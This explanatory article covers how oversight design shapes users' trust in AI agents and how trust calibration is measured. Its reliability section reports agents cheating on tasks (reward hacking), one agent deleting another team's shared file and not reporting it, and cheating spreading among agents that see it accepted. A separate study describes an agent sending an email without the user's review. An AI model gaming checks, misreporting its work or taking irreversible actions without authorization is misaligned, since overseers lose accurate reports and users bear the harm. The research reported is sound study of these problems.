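# Users' trust in AI agents: how oversight design changes it and why it is often miscalibrated

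## What trust in an AI agent means and how users oversee agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running code, browsing the web or buying things. It acts on the user's behalf, often over many steps that nobody watches, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it. Users have to decide how far to trust an agent, and designers give them oversight controls, which are features that let them see, approve, stop, redirect or undo what the agent does. What these controls show can raise or lower a user's trust, and a user who already trusts the agent may hardly look at what they show.

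### Where a user can look and step in

Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights and a hotel for a three-day conference in Lisbon. The hotel must be within walking distance of the venue, everything must be refundable, and the total must be no more than €900.

Before the agent starts, the user can limit which accounts and cards it may use and how much it may spend, and can review its plan. The plan shows how the agent has interpreted the request. If the agent has treated €900 as the budget for the hotel alone, the user can correct the mistake before anything is booked. A sensible plan is only weak evidence that the agent will carry it out well, or keep to it when a booking site behaves unexpectedly.

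While working, an agent can pause before an action and display an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow that one action, such as paying an airline €312 for a ticket. The user learns what the agent is about to do, but usually little about the flights it didn't choose. Users also become less attentive to prompts as they repeat, a decline called approval fatigue.

A live view shows the agent's pages and clicks as they happen. The user may also have buttons to pause or stop the agent, a box for sending new instructions, and a way to take over the browser. A user who is watching can notice, for example, that the agent has spent ten minutes on a site that keeps rejecting the payment card. But most people delegate a task so they can do something else, so they may not be watching when a problem occurs.

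When the agent finishes, it gives the user a short summary of the result (trip booked, €871) and a trace, which is a record of its steps, reasoning text and screenshots. The trace matters because it can reveal silent errors, which are mistakes that cause no failed test, warning or visible fault. For example, if the agent books a non-refundable room instead of a refundable one, the confirmation email looks much the same, and a user who reads only the summary may not notice until the conference moves online and they need to cancel.

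Users can also undo some of an agent's actions afterwards, for example by cancelling a hotel booking or restoring a deleted calendar entry. They mostly learn which actions are reversible by trying to reverse them, and some, such as sending an email to a conference organiser, can't be undone. Undo reduces the harm from mistakes but doesn't improve the agent's work, so a user may reasonably give the agent more work without trusting it more.

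### Five roles for the user

Few products offer all of these controls at once, and the selection determines what kind of job the user has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the role each leaves to the user. Autonomy, in the essay's sense, is the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. Applied to the Lisbon trip, the levels look like this:

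| Level and user's role | Who does the work | How the user steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and books; the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising hotel reviews | The user calls on the agent and approves anything it suggests doing |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work, the agent perhaps on flights and the user on the hotel | The user edits the plan directly and can take over the agent's work at any time |
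| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and books, and consults the user about preferences | The user comments, requests changes or pauses the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until something blocks it | The user supplies passwords, resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions such as payments |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

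The essay mainly argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Users can see how often an agent interrupts them far more easily than how often it is right, so they may trust an agent that never asks for help because they assume it doesn't need any.

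More user involvement does not always improve the outcome. *Levels of Autonomy* warns that approvers may drift into "meaningless rubber stamping" and leaves open how to prevent it. It also says that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. A user's level of involvement can also change within a single task. For example, a traveller might be an observer while the agent compares fares and an approver when it reaches the payment page.

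### How widely people use agents

Agent users are still a small minority of AI users, but their number is growing fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total audience at 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI also reported more than 35 million weekly users for its two agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活 in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about 3% of the total.

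By volume of output, however, agents account for more than half of what OpenAI's enterprise and business platforms produce in the European Union, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier figure because one agent task can generate far more text and code than a conversation. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults and found that one in five delegate work to AI, including chatbots as well as agents.

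How people use agents may matter more for oversight than how many people use them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed usage data from OpenAI's Codex, which began as a tool for programmers. Its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submit at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours, by the researchers' estimate, has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, and Codex users are probably keener on agents than most people. Still, someone running three agents cannot follow three live views closely, and a day's worth of finished work takes much longer to check than a flight booking.

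### Reliability, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people use these three words interchangeably. Reliability is a property of the agent. It is how often the agent does a given kind of task correctly and within the limits the user set. An agent that books an excellent itinerary to Lisbon for €950 has failed if that is over the user's limit.

Trust in an AI agent is an attitude the user holds. The standard account of trust comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. The "agent" can be an autopilot or another person, but the definition fits AI agents unchanged.

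Reliance is what the user does, such as delegating a task, approving an action or accepting finished work without checking it. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, might use the same booking agent, which gets 95 of every 100 bookings right. Ana trusts it completely, but her employer requires her to check every fare by hand, so she relies on it very little. Ben doubts it, but he taps "approve" without reading because he is about to board a plane. The agent is equally reliable for both, but anyone who inferred trust from the approval log would wrongly conclude that Ben trusts it more than Ana does.

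Lee and See keep the terms apart for this reason. In their model, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and users' confidence in their own skill affect the later steps. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying itself. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse the effects of trust with the effects of everything else that drives behaviour. A rising approval rate, for example, might mean that users trust the agent more or that they are busier.

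Lee and See also name three kinds of information that trust rests on. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it before. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Most oversight controls supply information about performance or process. Past bookings show performance, while plans, live views and traces show some of the process. Purpose is harder to show, because a traveller can watch every click and still not know whether the agent's maker earns a commission from certain hotels. This gap matters because, as Lee and See read the research, trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one, which can be volatile.

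### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust is trust above what the agent's reliability warrants, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust below it. Their review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought.

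Users' trust should match how reliable the agent is, so more trust is an improvement only for users who have too little. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about current technology, and even treats the questionnaire answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That answer is a reasonable warning sign, but it can't define overtrust, because a trust score alone doesn't show whether the trust is excessive. Complete trust in a system that never fails at the task in question would be perfectly calibrated.

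Trust that matches an agent's ability on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between trust and what the system can do, from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Researchers have formulas that score the two separately. Suppose the booking agent handles 98 of 100 simple return flights correctly but only 60 of 100 multi-city itineraries, and a user requests equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 79%. A user who expects 79% on every booking is right on average, but she trusts the agent too little on return flights and too much on multi-city itineraries. She double-checks return flights that hardly need it and approves itineraries that fail four times in ten. Another user expects 88% on the simple flights and 50% on the complicated ones. He trusts the agent too little on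 both, but he can tell which bookings most need checking. For someone with limited attention for oversight, the second user's kind of error is often the better one to have.

Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust. Trust has high functional specificity when it applies to particular functions. For example, a user can trust the agent to search for fares without also trusting it to negotiate a refund. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capabilities change. If an airline redesigns its checkout page or a developer replaces the model inside the agent, a user who goes by last month's results is basing their trust on what the agent could do before the change.

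### What earlier automation taught

These concepts come from decades of research on cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges, where people had already faced several of the problems that ordinary users now face with agents.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It produces two types of error. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong suggestion, for example by accepting a hotel that the agent describes as refundable when the hotel's no-refund terms are open in the next tab. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because they relied on the system to flag it and it didn't, for example when the agent doesn't mention that a traveller's passport expires next week and the traveller doesn't check.

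Complacency is a failure of monitoring in which people watch a system less closely because they regard its output as dependable. They then detect fewer of its malfunctions than they would if they were doing the job by hand. Researchers had usually studied complacency separately from automation bias until a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treated both as problems of attention. The review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This is close to normal for users of AI agents, who have generally handed over a task in order to do something else.

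In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to remove the unreliable human from a system leave that person with the tasks they could not automate, plus the job of monitoring the rest. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they seldom use them. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer has been installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has no sound basis for checking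 those decisions and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to AI agents. Bainbridge wrote about trained operators and processes that could be dangerous to halt, such as flying an aircraft. An agent's user can usually pause it without hurting anyone, though stopping partway can cause problems, such as leaving a traveller with a paid flight and no hotel. Many users could also have done the task themselves and can recognise a bad result. That advantage shrinks as people delegate work they could not do or do not understand. The user of a booking agent, unlike a plant operator, has also probably had no training in supervising it.

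## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

To find out whether users' trust in an agent is calibrated, a researcher has to measure both their trust and the agent's reliability on the same task, then compare them. A satisfaction survey or a benchmark score is not enough on its own, because the survey describes only the user and the benchmark only the agent.

### The procedure

To measure the booking agent's reliability, the researcher first gives it a few hundred bookings like those its users ask for, then checks each result against the request, including the spending limit and the refund terms. A published benchmark score is a poor substitute, because the agent may do much better or worse on the benchmark's tasks than on these bookings.

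The researcher next measures stated trust by asking users, before they learn how a booking turned out, how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the agent got it right. Many questionnaires instead ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust this agent", on a scale from 1 to 7. Those ratings can show whether trust rose or fell, but not whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time. A probability can be compared with a success rate because both have the same unit, but it leaves out part of what Lee and See mean by trust, such as beliefs about the designers' purpose.

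Researchers can measure reliance from logs of what users do, such as which bookings they accept or reject. The logs should also record whether a user opened the fare rules before accepting, because someone who checks a booking carefully relies on the agent differently from someone who taps "approve" without reading.

The researcher can then compare stated trust with reliability to see whether users expect the right success rate, and compare each decision with the true quality of the result to see whether they notice errors. Some users will do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a traveller in a hurry may expect the right success rate but miss every error.

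Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to automate the comparison while a person uses a chatbot. Their system estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. A difference above a set threshold counts as overtrust, and a difference equally far below zero counts as undertrust. They ran fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks and found problems with the design. The trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand, and thresholds meant to make the system more responsive to risk failed to do so. They concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of two summary numbers. Their trust estimate also mixes trust with reliance, because about 85% of it comes from whether users accept the chatbot's output.

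### Scoring stated trust

The simplest score is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy:

gap = mean confidence − share of tasks the agent got right

If users are 95% confident on average and the agent is right 90% of the time, the gap is +5 percentage points, which indicates overtrust. A negative gap indicates undertrust.

A gap of zero can hide errors that cancel out. The booking agent used by the earlier pair of users gets 98% of simple return flights right but only 60% of multi-city itineraries. Suppose each user requests 100 of each type. One user, Clara, expects 79% accuracy on both types, while the other, David, expects 88% on the flights and 50% on the itineraries.

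Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use three further scores to judge how well an agent's own confidence predicts its success. The same arithmetic works for a user's confidence in the agent:

- Calibration error groups the predictions by confidence level, takes the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the differences in proportion to group size.
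- Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence. With ties counted as half, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success is 1 and a failure is 0. Lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

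| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 79% | 69% |
| Gap | 0 points | −10 points |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 10 points |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.140 |

Clara is perfectly calibrated by both usual measures, yet David has the better Brier score. Her calibration error is zero only because she gives every prediction the same confidence level, which puts them all in one group. The researcher can see the problem by calculating the gap separately for each kind of task. Clara's gap is −19 points on simple flights and +19 on multi-city itineraries, while David's is −10 on both.

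### Scoring what users accept and reject

Two rates measure how well users tell an agent's good actions from its bad ones. The catch rate is the share of the agent's wrong or harmful actions that the user notices and rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct actions that the user rejects.

Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 tasks. User A accepts every result. User B checks each result and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. A decision is sound if the user accepts a correct result or rejects a wrong one.

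| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Results accepted | 100 | 85 |
| Catch rate | 0 of 10 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False rejection rate | 0 of 90 (0%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Sound decisions | 90 | 87 |
| Loss, if a missed error costs 20 and a false rejection costs 1 | 200 | 89 |

User A makes more sound decisions than B without checking anything, because most results are correct. But B does far better once losses are counted. A misses ten errors and loses 200, while B misses four and loses 80, plus 9 for false rejections. With these catch rates, B comes out ahead whenever a missed error loses more than one and a half times as much as a false rejection. This leaves out the time B spends checking. If that time added a loss of more than about 1.1 per result, B would lose more overall than A does by accepting everything.

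A third user, C, rejects 15 results at random. On average, C catches 1.5 errors, rejects 13.5 correct results and loses 183.5. B and C both accept 85% of the agent's work, so a dashboard of approval rates would show no difference between them. How often users agree with an agent or approve its actions therefore doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, offers a way to separate B's skill from B's general readiness to reject. Let H be the catch rate and F the false rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

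sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity (d′) is how well the user tells wrong results from correct ones, and it is zero for someone like User C, who rejects both at the same rate. The criterion (c) is positive if the user leans towards accepting results and negative if they lean towards rejecting them. For User B, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5.

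A designer needs both numbers because a change to the interface can affect either one. A red banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" might lead users to reject more bookings, both good and bad. The catch rate and false rejections would both rise, and d′ might not change. Putting the hotel's refund terms next to the price could raise d′, because it would help users tell a good booking from a bad one.

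The formulas also show that B is too lenient, given the losses assigned to each kind of mistake. The standard model assumes that the suspiciousness of correct and wrong results follows two normal curves of equal width. Under this model, the criterion that minimizes the loss for someone with B's sensitivity is about −0.5. With that criterion, B would catch nine of the ten errors and reject about 36 correct results, and the loss would fall from 89 to about 56. Few people would put up with an agent whose correct work they reject 40% of the time, which suggests that false rejections often do more harm than designers assume.

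User A's sensitivity is undefined because z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts often avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. Here that would give A a d′ of about 0.85, but only because the numbers of correct and wrong results are unequal (90 and 10). When many users never reject anything, the raw counts are more informative.

### Planting errors

User B's catch rate of 60% is based on only ten errors, so its 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 31% to 83%. Collecting more errors is slow, because an agent that is right 90% of the time takes 2,000 tasks to make 200 errors, and one that is right 98% of the time takes 10,000. Also, nobody marks which results were wrong in ordinary use, so the silent errors, which matter most, are missing from the logs.

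A seeded-error test avoids both problems. The researcher takes results she knows are correct, alters some of them (for example, by swapping a refundable room for a non-refundable one), and mixes them with unaltered results. Users then review the whole set as usual. Because the researcher knows where the errors are, she can calculate the catch rate and the false rejection rate. She also has to make sure that no altered booking goes through. One experiment on approval prompts, with 1,053 testers, was a seeded-error test. If users also rate their confidence in each decision, the researcher can learn how sure they were when they missed an error.

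Researchers who study agents have started to use a similar method. Some agents cheat by satisfying a task's automated checks while violating its intent, which is called reward hacking. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually detect it through human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds opportunities to cheat into computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

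Using more seeded errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If users catch 5 of 20, the catch rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%. If they catch 50 of 200, the estimate is still 25%, but the interval narrows to about 20% to 31%. When comparing two designs, a researcher needs about 150 seeded errors for each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 40%.

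Those figures are right only if every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person are correlated because some people check carefully and catch most errors, while others catch hardly any. Suppose 20 people each review 10 seeded errors, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2. The 200 decisions then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval around 25% widens to about 16% to 36%. Recruiting more people usually narrows the interval more than giving each person more errors to find.

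The errors also have to be realistic. A hotel in the wrong country is easy to spot, and a test full of such mistakes will make both the users and the interface look better than they are. The agent's own past failures are a better source. The frequency of errors also matters, because users soon learn to look for them if a fifth of the results in a test are wrong. The same users may be much less alert at home, where one booking in fifty has an error, which would fit Bainbridge's point that attention fades when little happens. A catch rate from a short test with many errors is therefore best treated as optimistic.

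### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Asking users how much they trust an agent takes less effort than running seeded tests, but it assumes that their behaviour matches their answers. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, provide some evidence on how closely stated trust and behaviour are connected. They recruited 56 people through the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science and engineering students. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events, and then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of these answers did come from an AI system, others were correct answers labelled as AI output, and one later group also saw deliberate mistakes.

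After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also chose what they would do if they had a similar video to summarise: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate the job fully. The 392 trials came out like this:

| Choice for a similar future task | Low trust (0–2) | High trust (3–4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 88 | 26 | 114 |
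| Use it and check the output | 84 | 146 | 230 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 | 48 |

Trust and delegation had a rank correlation of 0.52. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% interval 7 to 31). But participants kept control by checking or rejecting in 79% of high-trust trials (172 of 217). Even at the maximum trust rating, they checked in 37 of 64 trials.

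A designer who sees high scores on a trust questionnaire therefore can't conclude that users have stopped checking. A designer who sees flat scores could also miss a rise in delegation. The odds of stronger delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, or roughly threefold between the first task and the seventh, while trust ratings showed no such trend. If that pattern holds for real agents, users could hand over more and more work while their scores on a monthly trust survey stay the same. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and the interval only just excludes no change. They can't tell whether participants were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired.

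Some participants could also inspect and edit a diagram of the people, objects and actions the AI identified in the video. Those participants were more willing to delegate, but the match between their trust and their delegation did not reliably improve. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result is still a reason to be careful with any feature that has only been shown to increase delegation.

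A more basic limit of the study as a guide to oversight is that it measured delegation with a questionnaire. Participants did not delegate any work, and they could answer "I would check it" without spending time checking. People with a real deadline may check much less than these students said they would. The analysis also compares trust with intended delegation, not with whether the AI's answers were right. It therefore counts a user who trusts a system highly and still checks its work as a mismatch, although her trust may match the system's reliability and she may be checking because the task is important.

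Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what they call enacted delegation traces, which log the user's behaviour rather than the agent's steps. Each trace would cover how much of the task the user hands over, what checking they do afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. Nobody has yet tested the method, but it would show differences in oversight that a single label such as "verified" hides, like the difference between glancing at one frame of a video and independently reconstructing the whole answer.

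This suggests that questionnaires should ask about a specific task immediately after it, ask for a probability where possible, and keep questions about trust separate from questions about checking. Researchers have to use behavioural data to determine whether users actually check.

### Why an agent's reliability is hard to state

The comparisons above all need a figure for the agent's reliability, but a single success rate can hide whether failures are predictable. For example, two agents might both be right 90% of the time. One always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 10, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task. Users can learn which tasks to check or avoid with the first agent but not with the second, which will succeed on all five of five attempts at the same task only 59% of the time.

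Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, they run the agent several times, take the share of successes p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.64.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of what they call "reliability", meaning qualities that a success rate leaves out. Robustness is how well performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety is about whether the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows when it does. They use twelve metrics to measure the four dimensions. They exclude safety from the overall score because averaging could hide catastrophic damage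 that an agent does 1% of the time.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks involving web browsing and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each model on every task five times, and also tested it with reworded instructions and with tools that failed. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

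Recent models state confidence that is closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, models have not become noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest are worse at this. An agent's confidence may therefore be right on average and still be a poor guide for users who hope it will tell them which results to check.

A benchmark's answer key can contain errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those, the models had higher success rates and mostly looked better calibrated, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A faulty key would distort measurements of users in the same way, because a user who accepts a correct booking would seem to have missed an error.

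An agent's success rate also depends on more than its model. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that any reported result describes a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment it works in, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the commands available to an agent can change its success rate even if the model stays the same. A company that measures users' trust in its booking agent therefore needs that agent's success rate with its current tools and permissions, on the sites where it books.

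Cheating makes the problem worse, because a run in which the agent cheats can look like a success. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other end of the list, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

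Rates vary so widely between models that no single reliability figure is useful for AI agents as a group, and a user who switches models may need to trust the new one much more or much less. The figures for individual models are uncertain too. Faisal gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a user is 95% confident that this agent won't cheat on a task like those in the test, the data can't show whether that is too much trust or too little, because the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

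Counts of cheating also depend on what the tester detects. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of past agent tests for cheating and had people confirm every case it reported. This review removes false alarms, but the agency warns that its search tool may have missed other cases, so its counts are closer to a minimum than to a true rate.

The same agent can also behave very differently depending on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, running on six leading models, that were given a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When later given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the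 agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A reliability figure from tests of one agent working alone may therefore be far too high for several agents sharing a project.

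## Choosing how much to delegate for a given task and user

How closely a user should supervise an agent depends on how much its mistakes could cost as well as how often it makes them. A mistake may cost €5 in one task and €5,000 in another. The same control can also affect trust differently depending on the task. For example, an approval prompt reassures users before a payment but annoys them before a web search.

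The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they followed an agent according to risk, task complexity, time pressure and how much they already trusted it. One said that following an agent too closely turned "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Stakes

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile, even when they don't make mistakes more likely. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a task wrong, L the loss if nobody notices, and H the user's catch rate. Leaving aside false rejections, the average loss that a check prevents is:

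benefit of checking = H × p × L

For a user who catches 60% of errors, the booking agent from the earlier examples gives these results:

| Booking | Chance of an error | Loss if missed | Benefit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight for a holiday | 2% | €300 | €3.60 |
| Return flight to a job interview | 2% | €5,000 | €60 |
| Multi-city itinerary | 40% | €900 | €216 |

If a check takes €5 worth of the user's time, she should check the interview flight and the itinerary but not the holiday flight. She expects the agent to get 98% of return flights right in both cases, so she relies on it less for the interview flight without thinking it less reliable. She might still give it a lower score on a trust questionnaire for the interview flight, because she has more to lose.

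### Reversibility

The clearest evidence that people want different controls for different tasks comes from students who were new to delegation. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could do so many things. The documents were synthetic and the email account was a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including these three:

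| Task | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and the differences were statistically significant. They also trusted the agent least with the email, though the difference from the schedule was not significant. The researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but its ratings were close to those for finding a deadline. The check only gave advice, which a student could verify before submitting anything, whereas the email went to another person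 and could not be unsent.

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Many also thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

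One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email to the professor once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a review in case some detail needed adding or removing. For this student, asking for the email was different from approving its wording. A designer who treats the original request as permission for every later step will miss that difference.

The study can't show that irreversibility alone caused the reaction. The email had the lowest success rating, so some of the fall in trust may reflect the quality of the work. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, and it may have been the first time they saw the agent act on the outside world. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and say that a new experiment would be needed to separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to other people. They also inferred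 regret from written comments instead of asking students to rate it. Even so, the reaction is hard to dismiss, because every student complained about the email even though it went to a test account.

Designers can often make a task easier to reverse instead of asking users to supervise it more. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution when the task permits. An agent that saves an email as a draft has done nearly all the work, and the user can read it before deciding whether to send it. The paper also recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each type of consequential action, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, because they don't all need the same form.

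### Privacy

An agent often needs a user's calendar, notes or messages to act for them, and it can pass on what it finds there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how the right amount of supervision depends on what the agent knows in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They recruited 450 people in the US and asked each for some ordinary information and some real facts they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then wrote five messages for each participant in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

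The experiment varied the agent's access to information and its autonomy across nine groups of 50 participants. The agent could see all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none of it. At the lowest level of autonomy, it asked for approval before sending every message. At the middle level, it asked only when a detector found potentially sensitive information, and at the highest, it sent everything while the participant watched. Afterwards, participants rated their trust and privacy concern on seven-point scales.

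The table below shows how each group differed from people who approved every message from an agent with access to everything, calculated from the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues report.

| What the agent could see | Measure | Asks every time | Asks when risky | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Trust | 0 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| | Privacy concern | 0 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Non-sensitive information only | Trust | +0.88 | +0.65 | +0.86 |
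| | Privacy concern | −1.39 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Nothing | Trust | +0.97 | +0.87 | +0.65 |
| | Privacy concern | −2.07 | −1.04 | −1.44 |

When the agent could see everything, users trusted it more and were less concerned if it asked only about risky messages than if it asked about all of them. The estimated difference in trust is imprecise (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.93 points). Never asking made no significant difference to either measure. Keeping sensitive information away from the agent affected trust more than changing when it asked, so a designer worried about privacy should probably consider data access before approval prompts.

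Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking only about risky messages weakens the effect of personal data on trust and concern. For privacy concern, however, more than half of that weakening comes from people whose agent had no access to personal data. They were about one point more worried when the agent asked only about risky messages than when it asked every time. With no personal data to reveal, the agent had almost nothing to ask about, so these people mostly watched it send messages on its own.

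Participants also felt more in control when the agent asked only about risky messages than when it asked every time, provided it could see everything. They rated their control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.84), even though they had fewer chances to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while selective requests let them decide when it matters.

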